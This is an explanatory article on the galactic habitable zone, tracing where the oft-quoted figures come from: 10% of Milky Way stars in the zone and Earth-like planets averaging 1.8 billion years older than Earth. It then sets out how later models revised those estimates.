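# The size of the galactic habitable zone and the age of Earth-like planets

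## What is the galactic habitable zone, and how was it first drawn?

The galactic habitable zone is the region of a galaxy where stars are most likely to have planets fit for complex life, such as animals and plants, and not only microbes. For the Milky Way, astronomers usually draw it as a broad ring around the galactic center, with the Sun inside it. The ring has no sharp edges, and it shifts over billions of years. The astronomers Guillermo Gonzalez and Donald Brownlee and the paleontologist Peter Ward, all then at the University of Washington, named the idea in their 2001 paper *The Galactic Habitable Zone I. Galactic Chemical Evolution*.

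The 2001 paper contains neither of two claims that writers on alien life often make when discussing the zone: that it holds about 10% of the Milky Way's stars, and that the average Earth-like planet in the universe is 1.8 billion years older than Earth.

Parts of the idea are older than the name. In a 2005 review, *Habitable Zones in the Universe*, Gonzalez traced the discussion back to 1966, when Shklovsky and Sagan considered how a nearby exploding star would affect life on a planet. Marochnik in 1984 and Balázs in 1988 argued that the Sun's orbit matters because it keeps the Sun away from the galaxy's spiral arms. In 1997 Virginia Trimble looked at how the supply of heavy elements limits where and when habitable planets can form. The 2001 paper combined the constraints, which these authors had mostly considered one at a time, to define a single region.

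### Heavy elements and hazards

The big bang produced hydrogen, helium and little else. Stars fused those gases into heavier elements, and exploding stars (supernovae) scattered them into the gas that later formed new stars and planets. Earth consists mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, so a planet like it can form only from gas that earlier stars have enriched. The inner galaxy had more gas and formed stars faster, so its gas was enriched first. A star far from the center, or a very old one, may have formed from gas with too little of these elements to make an Earth-like planet.

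Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, and a star's share of metals its metallicity. They usually measure iron, which leaves clear lines in starlight, and compare it with the Sun on a logarithmic scale:

[Fe/H] = log₁₀(iron/hydrogen in the star) − log₁₀(iron/hydrogen in the Sun)

The Sun is at 0 on this scale by definition. A star at −0.3 has about half the Sun's metal content (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5), and a star at −1 has a tenth. Astronomers call one unit on the scale a dex.

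The crowding that enriches the inner galaxy also makes it more dangerous. Gonzalez's 2005 review put the peak of supernova activity at 5 kiloparsecs (kpc) from the center, with twice as many supernovae per unit area as near the Sun, which lies roughly 8 kpc out. One kpc is about 3,260 light-years. A supernova has to be close to do harm. The review cites a calculation that one would have to explode within about 8 parsecs (26 light-years) to double the ultraviolet light at Earth's surface, and that explosions this close should happen about 1.5 times per billion years.

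Passing stars are the other main hazard. They disturb the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun, and send some of its comets inward. Gonzalez estimated that at 4 kpc passing stars would disturb 5.3 times as many comets as they do here. His estimate includes only the higher density of stars, but stars there also move faster relative to one another, which weakens the effect somewhat.

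The case for an inner edge set by these hazards is weaker than the case for an outer edge set by a lack of metals. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026), which uses the EAGLE simulations of galaxy formation, reports that habitable time declines far from galactic centers because metals are scarce, but declines only slightly close to them, leaving a wide plateau between 1 and 10 kpc. This result is an average over galaxies of all masses, so the Milky Way could differ, but it gives little support to a sharp inner edge.

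### The 2001 paper

Gonzalez and colleagues based their galactic habitable zone on an older concept, the circumstellar habitable zone, which is the range of distances from a star at which a planet can keep liquid water on its surface. They took Earth as their standard for a habitable planet, so they required an ocean and some dry land, a good deal of oxygen, and a climate that stays stable for a very long time.

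Planet mass mattered most in their account. A small planet loses its atmosphere and its inner heat, while a very large one ends up with a deep ocean and no land. Following the planetary scientist John Lewis, they accepted anything from one third of an Earth mass to three Earth masses, and added that this range was probably too generous. They then tied mass to metallicity in two steps. The mass of a rocky planet, they assumed, grows as the 1.5 power of the density of the disk of material around the young star, and that density is proportional to the metal content of the original cloud. This gives

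planet mass (in Earth masses) = 10^(1.5 × [Fe/H])

At half the Sun's metallicity, the formula gives 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35 Earth masses, just above the lower limit of one third. The paper therefore sets the minimum for a star at about half the Sun's metallicity. The upper limit of three Earth masses corresponds to about twice solar metallicity, but the paper does not rule out more metal-rich systems on mass alone, because a cloud that makes oversized planets will probably make smaller ones too.

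The threshold depends heavily on the exponent. Charles Lineweaver, the astronomer behind both much-repeated numbers, had assumed a simple proportion instead of the 1.5 power, so a planet of one third of an Earth mass would need only a third of the Sun's metals. Gonzalez wrote in 2005 that the question needed more theoretical work. In his later survey of the evidence, *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025), he notes that small planets are less sensitive to metallicity than giant ones, which makes any firm cutoff for Earths harder to defend.

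With a threshold in hand, the authors could go through the galaxy part by part. The thin disk is the flat layer that contains the Sun and most current star formation, and its stars extend about 180 parsecs above and below the middle. The thick disk is a puffier layer of older stars, reaching about 600 parsecs. The bulge is the dense central region, where star formation peaked early. Around everything lies the halo, a sparse sphere of very old stars about 100 kpc in radius. Applying the mass formula to the typical metallicity of each part gives these planets:

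| Part of the galaxy | Typical [Fe/H] | Metals compared with the Sun | Planet mass (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin disk near the Sun, gas today | about 0 | about 100% | about 1 |
| Bulge | −0.2 | 63% | 0.5 |
| Thick disk | −0.6 | 25% | 0.13 |
| Halo | −1.5 | 3% | 0.006 |

The halo and most of the thick disk fall outside the zone. The bulge could have planets massive enough to be habitable, since many of its stars are richer in metals than the typical bulge star. But it has more magnesium and silicon relative to iron than the Sun does, so its planets should have relatively small iron cores. The paper excludes the bulge and the inner disk mainly because of radiation and comets, which it leaves for a later paper.

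That leaves the thin disk, where metallicity falls by 0.07 dex, or about 15%, with each kpc outward. From nearby stars Gonzalez had derived an equation for a star of age t (in billions of years) at distance R (in kpc), with the Sun at 8.5:

[Fe/H] = −0.01 − 0.07 × (R − 8.5) − 0.035 × t

The equation implies a distance for the zone's outer edge, although the paper doesn't state one. Setting [Fe/H] to −0.3 puts the edge at about 12.6 kpc for stars forming today and about 10.4 kpc for stars as old as the Sun. The edge moves outward by half a kpc every billion years, which is why the authors described the zone as a ring that migrates outward as heavy elements build up. A more recent value for the gradient, −0.06, would put today's edge about 0.7 kpc further out.

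The edge is sharp only if stars born at the same place and time have similar metallicities. If their metallicities vary widely, many metal-rich stars form outside the ring and many metal-poor ones form inside it. The calculation used a spread of 0.08 dex, equal to the change in average metallicity over about 1 kpc of distance from the galactic center. An earlier survey had found a spread of 0.25 dex, which would blur the edge over more than 3 kpc.

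Stars also move away from where they formed. The Sun has about 40% more metal than other stars of its age and location. By the equation above, gas as metal-rich as the Sun lay about 6 kpc from the galactic center when the Sun formed. Gonzalez's 2025 paper cites a more recent estimate of 5 kpc for the Sun's birthplace. To account for this movement, *Solar System Migration Points to a Renewed Concept* (2024) proposes replacing the fixed zone with "Galactic habitable orbits", the paths that stars take through changing surroundings.

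In the 2001 paper, the time at which a planet forms also affects its radioactive heat. Decaying potassium, thorium and uranium heat Earth's interior and help drive plate tectonics, the slow movement of the crust, which steadies the climate by recycling carbon dioxide. Thorium and uranium come from the explosions of massive, short-lived stars. Much of the iron comes from exploding white dwarfs, the remnants of longer-lived stars, and these explosions fall off more slowly as star formation declines. Iron therefore accumulates faster than thorium and uranium, and new planets contain less radioactive material for their size. Gonzalez and colleagues calculated that a twin of Earth forming today would, on reaching Earth's present age, produce 60% as much radioactive heat as Earth does now.

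That figure is uncertain. Their unadjusted model gave a planet formed at the same time as Earth only 36% of Earth's actual heat, so they rescaled the model to match. They said potassium was the least certain part of the calculation. Still, they concluded that the period in which the galaxy can make geologically active Earths is slowly ending.

The 2001 paper does not give the percentage of the Milky Way's stars that lie in the zone. It leaves estimates of the zone's size to "future papers". The 10% figure comes from Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, who published it in 2004, and Gonzalez himself credited it to them in his 2005 review. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) likewise credits the 2001 paper with introducing the zone and the 2004 paper with quantifying it.

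### The 20% in *Scientific American*

Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward (2001) set the acceptable range at 60 to 200% of the Sun's metallicity in their October *Scientific American* article, *Refuges for Life in a Hostile Universe*. At the upper end, they worried partly that planets would be too large and too wet, and partly that giant planets would migrate inward and destroy Earth-like planets. They wrote that stars forming now within that range mostly lie between 4.5 and 11.5 kpc from the galactic center, a region with about 20% of the galaxy's stars.

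The equation in the *Icarus* paper roughly reproduces the distances, giving about 4.1 kpc for the inner edge and 11.5 kpc for the outer one. The 20% is harder to reconstruct because the article doesn't show how it was calculated, and it looks low. The density of stars in the disk falls exponentially with distance from the galactic center. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* uses a decline of a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2.6 kpc, which would put about 42% of the disk's stars between 4.5 and 11.5 kpc. Including the bulge lowers the share, but to reach 20% the bulge would need to hold about as many stars as the whole disk, and standard estimates give it considerably fewer.

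The figure also includes every star in the region, whatever its age or metallicity. Many of these stars are too old to have formed with enough metals. According to the article, the typical new star near the Sun did not reach the 60% threshold until five or six billion years ago.

### Staying in step with the spiral arms

Gonzalez and colleagues added in the magazine that the zone could be "very narrow" if its stars must also rarely cross the galaxy's spiral arms. The arms contain many massive stars, which explode as supernovae, and giant gas clouds, which disturb comets. In the simplest model, the arms form a rigid pattern that turns at a constant rate. A star at one distance from the galactic centre, the corotation circle, keeps pace with the pattern and rarely crosses an arm. Stars closer in overtake the arms, and the arms overtake stars further out.

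Gronstal's NASA feature *Galactic Habitable Zones* (2001) reported Gonzalez's view that more than 95% of the galaxy's stars could not support habitable planets for this reason alone. The feature gives no calculation, but a simple estimate shows how the figure could be so high. *Dynamics of the spiral-arm corotation and its observable footprints* (2021) reworks the 1980s argument that a civilization takes about as long as the Sun's age to develop and that crossing an arm destroys it. With four arms, neighboring arms are about 12.5 kpc apart along the Sun's orbit. A star 100 parsecs off the corotation circle drifts relative to the arms at 2.8 km per second, so it takes about 4.5 billion years to get from one arm to the next. Stars further off cross sooner, so the safe belt is 200 parsecs wide. At the Sun's distance, it covers about 3% of the disk's area out to 10 kpc.

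The 2021 paper's own preferred zone consists of four banana-shaped "islands of life", about 1 kpc across, where the gravity of the spiral arms traps stars. Together they also cover just under 3% of that area.

All of this assumes that the arms turn as one rigid pattern and that the Sun sits near its corotation circle. Recent measurements differ on whether the Sun does. It circles the galaxy at about 28 km per second per kpc, so the arms would have to turn at nearly the same rate. *Deep Potential* (2025) puts corotation at 8.4 kpc, almost exactly where the Sun is, though it measures the combined effect of the arms and the galaxy's central bar. Bobylev, Bajkova and Smirnov (2025), in *The rotation speed of the spiral pattern in the Milky Way galaxy*, got either 9.1 or 6.8 kpc, depending on how they interpreted the motions of their sample. *Tracing the kinematic perturbations of the Milky Way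 spiral arms* (2026) favors a much slower pattern, at 10 to 20 km per second per kpc, which would move corotation out to about 12 kpc or beyond. These differences are too large to locate a belt only 200 parsecs wide.

The first assumption is weaker. Fedorov, Akhmetov and colleagues (2026), in *The kinematic response of RGB centroids and O–B stars*, tested it on stars from the Gaia space telescope, using models with four and five arms. The data did not support a constant pattern speed in any case. If the arms turn at different rates at different distances, there is no single circle where a star can stay clear of them, and the 95% exclusion is no longer justified.

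## Where does the figure of 10% of stars come from, and has it held up?

The 10% figure comes from *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, published by Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson in *Science* in 2004. They simulated the growth of the Milky Way and scored its stars by how well the time and place of their birth suited complex life. The most favorable region contained less than about 10% of all the stars ever formed. Researchers using other assumptions about planets and supernovae have since placed the best region almost anywhere from the inner galaxy to the outskirts, so the 10% figure holds only within the 2004 model.

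### The four factors

In the simulation by Lineweaver and colleagues, gas fell into the young galaxy in two overlapping episodes. The first built the halo and faded over about 1 billion years. The second started 1 billion years later, built the disk and faded over about 7 billion years. The simulation tracked the heavy elements that stars made and the gas they returned, between 2.5 and 20.5 kpc from the galactic center. The team chose its settings to match the observed distribution of stars, gas and metals across the galaxy, the metallicities of nearby stars and the composition of the Sun.

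This gave them a star formation rate, a metallicity and a supernova rate for each distance and date. For the stars born at a given distance and time, they multiplied four factors:

P_GHZ = SFR × P_metals × P_evol × P_SN

SFR is the star formation rate, which is included because more new stars mean more places where life could arise. P_metals is the chance that a star has Earth-like planets, given its metallicity. It is low for metal-poor stars and for very metal-rich ones, where giant planets are more likely to have destroyed any Earth-like planets. Lineweaver had worked out this relationship in a 2001 paper.

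P_evol is the chance that complex life has had enough time to evolve around a star. This took about 4 billion years on Earth, and the time needed elsewhere is assumed to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 4 billion years and a standard deviation of 1 billion. P_evol is the share of that distribution below the star's age, so it is 0.16 at 3 billion years, 0.5 at 4 billion and 0.84 at 5 billion.

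P_SN is the chance that complex life survives nearby supernovae. It depends on a star's exposure, which is the supernova rate at the star's distance from the galactic center, added up over the first 4 billion years of the star's life. P_SN is about 1 for a star with half Earth's exposure, 0.5 for one with twice Earth's exposure, and about 0 for one with four times Earth's exposure. Exposure in the inner disk was once 20 times Earth's, which rules out the early stars there.

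For a star 5 billion years old with half Earth's exposure, the product of the last two factors is 0.84 × 1 = 0.84. For a star 3 billion years old with twice Earth's exposure, it is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. With equal metallicities and star formation rates, the first star counts for about ten times as much as the second.

The authors called their supernova scale "somewhat arbitrary" and the use of a 4-billion-year timescale for life elsewhere "highly speculative". When they included simple life by dropping P_evol, the factor for the time complex life needs to evolve, the zone expanded to include stars forming today.

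### What the 10% counts

P_GHZ gives the relative number of suitable planetary systems from each place and time. It is not the probability that a star has life, because its first factor is a rate. Lineweaver and colleagues plotted it against distance from the galactic center and the stars' date of birth, then drew a contour around the region that holds 68% of the total. This region is a ring between about 7 and 9 kpc from the center that widens with time, and its stars formed between 8 and 4 billion years ago. The 10% is the share of the Milky Way's stars that fall inside the contour.

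A rough check gives a share close to 10%. If star density declines as assumed in the earlier check of the 20% figure, a ring from 7 to 9 kpc holds about 11% of the disk's stars. Counting only stars of the right age lowers that share, while letting the ring widen raises it.

The figure therefore measures how concentrated the promising systems are. If every star were equally promising, the contour containing 68% of the promising systems would also contain 68% of the stars. In the 2004 model it contains less than 10% of the stars, so stars inside the contour score on average at least 19 times as high as stars outside it.

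Many stars inside the contour may have no habitable planet, since the model only compares their chances with those of other stars. The other 32% of the promising systems lie outside the contour, among the remaining 90% of stars. The popular claim that one star in ten could support complex life is therefore a misreading of the figure. A second contour encloses 95% of the systems and must contain more stars, but the paper gives no percentage for it. The choice of 68% is a statistical convention with no biological meaning. It is the share of a normal distribution that lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

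The paper also called 10% an upper limit, because it left out several possible dangers, including collisions with gas clouds, orbits that are far from circular and outbursts from the galaxy's core. Adding any of these would shrink the zone. But the limit holds only if the four factors the paper included are right. Making any of them more lenient could push the figure above 10%.

Using Earth as the template also risks circular reasoning. The paper acknowledges that it is "not surprising" to find the Sun inside a zone defined partly by the Sun's metallicity, its supernova exposure and the pace of evolution on Earth. It argues that the metallicities of stars with known planets, the supernova rate and the galaxy's chemical history are independent evidence, and that the method did not force the Sun into the center of the zone. This answers only part of the objection, because the level of supernova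 exposure that counts as dangerous comes from Earth alone and strongly influences where the zone's inner edge falls.

### Changing the assumptions

The astrophysicist Nikos Prantzos challenged both the planet factor and the supernova factor in *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* (2008). In the 2004 model, the chance of forming an Earth-like planet rises in proportion to metallicity. The chance of a hot Jupiter, a giant planet close to its star that would have destroyed the Earth-like one, reaches 50% at twice the Sun's metallicity. For hot Jupiters, Prantzos instead used a measured relation in which the chance is 3% at the Sun's metallicity and rises with the square of metallicity, reaching 12% at twice the Sun's level. For Earth-like planets, he assumed a constant 40% chance around any star with more than a tenth of the Sun's metallicity, based on then-unpublished simulations.

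Later observations support him on the second point. *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy* (Gowanlock and Morrison, 2018), a review, cites data from the Kepler space telescope showing that small planets form around stars with a wide range of metallicities. If a tenth of the Sun's metals is enough, the outer edge of the zone largely disappears. *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (Spitoni, Palla and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which every part of the disk studied passed that threshold within the galaxy's first 250 million years. However, *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* found a decline in the metal-poor outskirts of galaxies, so metals may matter there to some degree.

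Prantzos objected that the supernova scale gives Earth less than a full chance of survival, although life here has survived, and gives a planet with four times Earth's exposure no chance. He calculated that a supernova explodes within 8 parsecs of the Sun about once every billion years. Four times that rate would still leave 250 million years between explosions, which he thought was probably long enough for life to recover on land, especially since much marine life would survive. He suggested that ten times Earth's exposure would be a safer cutoff, though still a poor measure of the danger.

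Prantzos still kept the 2004 supernova factor in his own calculation, for comparison. The chance that a star has a surviving Earth-like planet today was highest at about 10 kpc, but the peak was so broad that nearly the whole disk qualified. He then multiplied this chance by the density of stars, which moved the peak to the inner galaxy. He concluded that the galactic habitable zone "may have little or no significance at all".

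In *A Model of Habitability Within the Milky Way Galaxy* (2011), Gowanlock, Patton and McConnell replaced the supernova scale with a model disk of individual stars, some of which exploded. Each star had a mass, birth date, position and metallicity. An average explosion of a massive star sterilized land within 8 parsecs, and brighter explosions reached further. By their formula, a typical exploding white dwarf is dangerous out to about 19 parsecs.

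The timing of each explosion also mattered. A supernova did no harm before a planet had an ozone layer, which took more than 2 billion years to form. Land animals then needed 1.55 billion uninterrupted years to develop. If a supernova struck a planet that already had land animals, the ozone layer took 0.4 to 2.25 billion years to return, and animals took up to another 1.55 billion years to spread over the land again.

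Between 27% and 36% of stars, depending on the assumed mix, never came close enough to a supernova to be sterilized. Many of the others had long enough gaps between explosions for complex life to develop. In Gowanlock and colleagues' preferred version, 1.2% of all stars had a planet that could have supported complex life at some time, compared with 1.7% in a version with more small stars. Half of these planets lay within 4.4 kpc of the center, in a region that the 2004 model mostly excludes. The share of stars with such a planet ranged from about 2.7% in the inner galaxy to 0.25% in the outer.

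Only 1.2% of the model's stars had a suitable planet, mostly because the model contained few planets in the circumstellar habitable zone. About 5% of its stars had a planet there, and roughly a quarter of those planets met the model's criteria for time and supernovae. Gowanlock and Morrison cite a later estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have an Earth-size planet in that zone. If the same were true of all stars, the same criteria would leave about 5% of stars with a suitable planet.

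The concentration in the inner galaxy is harder to dismiss. Gowanlock and colleagues assumed that metal-rich stars have more habitable planets, which favors the inner disk. But Prantzos also found the largest numbers there without that assumption, because the inner disk has so many more stars.

Different assumptions about supernovae can still reverse this result. Spitoni and colleagues set the survival chance to 0 wherever the supernova rate exceeds a threshold and to 1 everywhere else. When the threshold is twice the average rate in the Sun's neighborhood over the past 4.5 billion years, the number of stars with habitable planets peaks at 8 kpc. When the threshold equals that average, the peak moves to 10 kpc and no stars at 4 kpc have habitable planets. The stricter threshold also reduces the number of roughly Sun-like stars with habitable planets in the ring around 8 kpc from 1.12 billion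 to 391 million. But it is hard to defend, since most of the thin disk's history in the Sun's neighborhood would then count as lethal.

Both counts are probably too high. Spitoni and colleagues kept the 40% chance of an Earth-like planet to compare their results with earlier models, but they also cited a newer estimate of 15 to 20% for Sun-like stars.

Gowanlock and Morrison compared eight models and found this kind of disagreement throughout. In one simulation, the zone ran from 2 to 13 kpc. In another, the best region was at about 16 kpc because crowded regions and those with rapid star formation were treated as uninhabitable. They blamed much of the disagreement on cutoffs in the supernova rate, which tend to create a sharp inner edge. Results also differ because some authors look for the place where a star is most likely to have a habitable planet, and others for the place with the most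 habitable planets.

### Stars that move

The 2004 model assumes that a star spends its whole life at one distance from the galaxy's center, which is probably wrong for the Sun. *Solar System Migration Points to a Renewed Concept* describes simulations of 10,000 stars that started about 5 kpc from the center, where the Sun probably formed. When the galaxy's central bar slowed down over time and its spiral arms came and went, 0.8% of the stars ended up at about the Sun's present distance. For up to 2 billion years after its birth, the Sun may have passed through regions with more star formation, and so more supernovae, than its present surroundings. The star formation rate at its birthplace was about 2.5 times the rate near the Sun today, and dangerous gamma-ray bursts were about three times as common.

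This directly affects the supernova scale, because Lineweaver and colleagues calculated Earth's exposure as if it had always been 8.5 kpc from the center. If supernovae follow star formation, and the Sun spent 2 of its first 4 billion years where stars formed at 2.5 times the local rate, Earth's exposure would be 1.75 times the value they used. On their scale, Earth would then have had only slightly better than even odds of keeping its complex life. A scale based on this higher exposure would allow more supernovae and move the zone's inner edge closer to the center.

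Two stars that formed at the same distance from the galactic center, and are at the same distance now, may also have faced very different dangers in between. The proposal to replace the zone with "galactic habitable orbits" includes no percentage to compare with the 10%, because an estimate would require knowing the past orbits of a large sample of stars.

Near the Sun, migration seems to affect where stars with habitable planets came from more than how many there are. Spitoni and colleagues were the first to include migration in a detailed chemical model of the zone. They found almost the same number of these stars around 8 kpc with migration as without, because arrivals balanced departures. With migration, 44% of them had formed there, while about 25% came from around 6 kpc, 17% from around 4 kpc and 12% from around 10 kpc. The number rose more in the outer galaxy, where strong migration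 increased it by a factor of up to five at 18 kpc, though from a low base.

The amount of migration is uncertain. Spitoni and colleagues compared their model with 124 nearby stars that have small planets. About 77% of the real stars appeared to be local, compared with 54% in the model. But the measurements detect only some kinds of migration, so the true local share may be lower.

*Dynamical aspects of Galactic habitability in N-body simulations* (2023) also found more stars moving outward to the Sun's neighborhood than inward. Close encounters between stars were too rare to endanger most planetary systems, even those closer to the galactic center than the Sun. By this account, the Sun is a metal-rich star that came from closer to the center, and its system is typical of habitable ones.

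### Why the percentages don't match

Even with an agreed model of the galaxy, the published figures would differ, because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineweaver and colleagues | Stars born in the region that holds 68% of the most promising systems | All stars ever formed in the Milky Way | Less than about 10% |
| Gowanlock and colleagues | Stars with a planet that could have supported complex life at some time | All stars in the model disk | 1.2 to 1.7% |
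| Estimate cited by Gowanlock and Morrison | Stars with an Earth-size planet in the circumstellar habitable zone | Sun-like stars | 22% |

The 20% in *Scientific American* is a different figure, which covers stars of every age. Multiplying the 10% by the 22% would not give the share of stars with habitable planets, because the 2004 model already used the chance of an Earth-like planet to draw its contour, and the 22% applies only to Sun-like stars. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) points out that astronomers have redefined "Earth-like planet", "Sun-like star" and "habitable zone" as their understanding of habitability has changed.

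Two papers by Helmut Lammer, Manuel Scherf and Laurenz Sproß add much stricter requirements. *Eta-Earth Revisited I* defines an "Earth-like Habitat" as a rocky planet at a distance from its star that suits complex life, with an atmosphere of mainly nitrogen and oxygen and a little carbon dioxide. The limits on each gas come from the levels that animals on Earth can tolerate. Scherf, Lammer and Sproß (2024) then estimated the largest number of such planets that the galactic disk could hold in *Eta-Earth Revisited II*. They considered whether the atmosphere would survive the star's radiation, whether the planet would have both oceans and land, and whether it might need a large moon.

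They estimated a maximum of 250,000 planets (range 10,000 to 7.4 million) if the air may contain up to 10% carbon dioxide. With a limit of 1%, the maximum was 60,000 (range 1,000 to 2.8 million).

Most of the gap between these numbers and the earlier ones comes from the extra requirements for the planets themselves, not from location in the galaxy. For their main estimate, Scherf and colleagues used the supernova danger from the same version of the 2011 model that gave 1.2%. That version has roughly 50 billion stars, so 1.2% is about 600 million stars, or 2,400 times the cap of 250,000.

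Like the 10%, the cap is a maximum only if the requirements behind it are necessary, and further requirements would lower it. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* (Spohn, Roberge and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by Lineweaver, lists Earth's atmosphere and large moon among features that may be both important and rare. It also reports the objection that such lists rely too heavily on life as we know it. Assumptions about what life needs can change the cap considerably. For example, raising the carbon dioxide limit from 1% to 10% roughly quadruples it.

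## Are Earth-like planets on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth?

Most Earth-like planets in the universe are probably older than Earth, and 1.8 billion years is a reasonable but rough estimate of the average gap. The figure comes from Lineweaver's *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001), which covers planets of Sun-like stars in the whole universe. For the Milky Way alone, the 2004 model of the galactic habitable zone gave an average age either 1 billion years above or below Earth's, depending on one assumption about evolution.

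### From metals to ages

Lineweaver first worked out the relationship between metallicity and Earth-like planets that the 2004 model later used:

P_HE = P_PE × (1 − P_DE)

P_HE is the chance that a star harbors Earths, P_PE is the chance that it produces them, and P_DE is the chance that giant planets destroy them.

Lineweaver assumed that P_PE rises in a straight line from zero, for a star with a tenth of the Sun's metals, to 1 at [Fe/H] = 0.6, or about four times the Sun's metals. He based the line on simulations in which more solid material around a young star made its rocky planets heavier, so that more of them reached Earth's mass range. The value of 1 only sets the scale, so P_HE can be used to compare stars but does not give the share of them that have Earths.

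Lineweaver estimated P_DE from the published metallicities of 32 stars with giant planets on fairly close orbits. He compared these with the metallicities of nearby Sun-like stars, scaling their number so that the 32 hosts made up 5.6% of the total, the average success rate of planet searches at the time. P_DE at each metallicity is the number of hosts divided by the scaled number of stars. He called all the giants "hot Jupiters", although some orbit as far out as three times the Earth-Sun distance.

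The paper's rounded inputs give these values:

| [Fe/H] | Metals (Sun = 1) | P_PE | P_DE | P_HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | near 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Lineweaver's full curve peaks at [Fe/H] = 0.135, about 1.4 times the Sun's metals, and then falls steeply.

He then needed to know how many stars of each metallicity formed at each date. Stars make metals, so he added up the universe's star formation over time to get the average metallicity of star-forming gas, and let individual regions vary around that average by 0.3 dex. Weighting P_HE by this spread gave f, the relative ability of the stars born at a given date to harbor Earths:

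planet formation rate = 0.05 × star formation rate × f

The 0.05 is the share of star-forming material that ends up in Sun-like stars. Early on, f was very small. For example, when the average metallicity was a tenth of the Sun's, only about 1% of regions would have had at least half the Sun's metallicity. Earths therefore began forming about 1.5 billion years after stars did.

Star formation was also about ten times faster in the early universe than now, so many Earth-like planets still formed long ago. Lineweaver estimated that Earth-like planets are on average 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years old, which is 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and that 74 ± 9% of them are older than Earth.

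The ±0.9 billion years is the uncertainty in the average, and most of it comes from the star formation rate. The ages of individual planets vary much more. 68% of the planets are between 3.3 and 9.3 billion years old.

The estimate covers stars of 0.8 to 1.2 solar masses and assumes that the mix of large and small stars has never changed. It also assumes that no Earth-like planet survives in a system with a giant planet orbiting close to the star, and it does not count the giant's moons as Earth-like planets. Lineweaver warned that the whole age distribution would shift if Earth-like planets need a minimum metallicity and form freely above it.

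He listed four more assumptions needed to treat these ages as the ages of planets with life: life needs elements heavier than hydrogen and helium; it exists mainly on the surfaces of planets in circumstellar habitable zones; other hazards that change over time, such as supernovae, matter less than metals; and life lasts once it has started.

### Why the Milky Way gives a different answer

In their 2004 model of the Milky Way, Lineweaver and colleagues found that the stars suited to complex life are on average about 1 billion years older than the Sun, and that about 75% of them are older than it. When they left out the 4 ± 1 billion years they had allowed for complex life to evolve, the stars were on average about 1 billion years younger than the Sun, and only about 30% were older.

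The allowance reverses the answer because it gives young stars little weight. A star 2 billion years old gets a weight of 0.02, and one of the Sun's age gets about 0.7. For example, if 30 of 100 suitable stars are older than the Sun and the other 70 are younger, with ages spread evenly, the older stars count as about 29 after weighting and the younger ones as about 12. Roughly 70% of the weighted total is then older than the Sun, which is close to the published 75%.

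The 2001 estimate includes no such allowance, so its average of 1.8 billion years older than Earth is more fairly compared with the second Milky Way result, an average of 1 billion years younger than the Sun. The two differ partly because the model galaxy gathered gas for its disk slowly and kept forming stars, and partly because the 2004 model uses supernovae to rule out many early stars.

In *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way*, a student dissertation at the University of Exeter, Legassick (2015) found a larger gap. He counted stars similar to the Sun that had more than a tenth of its metal content, had escaped nearby supernovae for long enough and were at least 3.8 billion years old. About 77% of them were older than the Sun, by an average of 3.13 billion years. All the suitable stars together averaged 2.42 billion years older than the Sun, which is the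 better figure to compare with the 2004 result.

The age requirement again explains much of the result. It excludes stars more than about 0.75 billion years younger than the Sun, so most of the stars in the final count are almost certain to be older than the Sun. Legassick also gave every star above the metallicity threshold an equal chance of having Earths, so many old stars count for more than they do in the 2004 model.

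His model has known faults. It makes the gas at the Sun's birthplace almost twice as rich in iron as the Sun, and it contains only about a third of the stars and gas that astronomers observe near the Sun. He also suspected a coding error in the calculation of the rate of one type of supernova and replaced it with a fixed ratio. At the Sun's distance from the galactic center, the average suitable star in his model was only 0.24 billion years older than the Sun.

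### Later estimates for the universe

Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, left out the effect of metallicity on Earth-like planets. They reconstructed the star formation histories of galaxies, covering more than 90% of the stars formed in cosmic history, and assumed that Earth-like planets form in fixed proportion to stars. They defined an Earth-like planet as one whose radius and orbital period are both within a factor of e (about 2.7) of Earth's.

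They found that Earth formed after about 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist today, in both the Milky Way and the universe. A minimum metallicity of [Fe/H] = −1.5 would remove less than 10% of the planets, because few stars formed with less metal.

Earth seems to have formed early if future Earth-like planets are counted. When it formed, galaxies had turned only 8% of their available gas into stars. If the remaining gas eventually forms stars too, at least 92% of the Earth-like planets that will ever exist will be younger than Earth. For the Milky Way and Andromeda, which will probably merge, the share is about 61%. Most of these planets would form between 100 billion and 1 trillion years from now.

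Behroozi and Peeples also explained why a civilization like ours should expect its planet to have formed later than most existing planets. Civilization appeared on Earth 4.6 billion years after the planet formed, but at its current rate of star formation, the Milky Way would take about 20 billion years to double its stellar mass, so few planets have formed since Earth did. A civilization that took far longer to develop would see many more planets younger than its own and conclude that its own had formed early.

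In *Terrestrial Planets Across Space and Time*, Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016) applied Lineweaver's method with updated inputs and a detailed simulation of galaxies. They counted rocky planets of up to 2 Earth radii and 10 Earth masses, whether habitable or not. The average age was 7 ± 1 billion years for planets of Sun-like stars and 8 ± 1 billion years for planets of red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler stars. Before rounding, these averages exceed Earth's age by 2.8 and 3.9 billion years.

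Planets around red dwarfs are older on average than those around Sun-like stars because red dwarfs live longer than the present age of the universe. The heavier Sun-like stars have already died, and about a third of all planets around Sun-like stars were lost with them.

Zackrisson and colleagues put the difference from the 2001 result down mainly to Lineweaver's stronger metallicity effect, which suppresses planets around the metal-poor stars of the early universe. The two results for Sun-like stars still agree within their errors. (The 2016 paper misquotes Lineweaver's error as ±1.9.)

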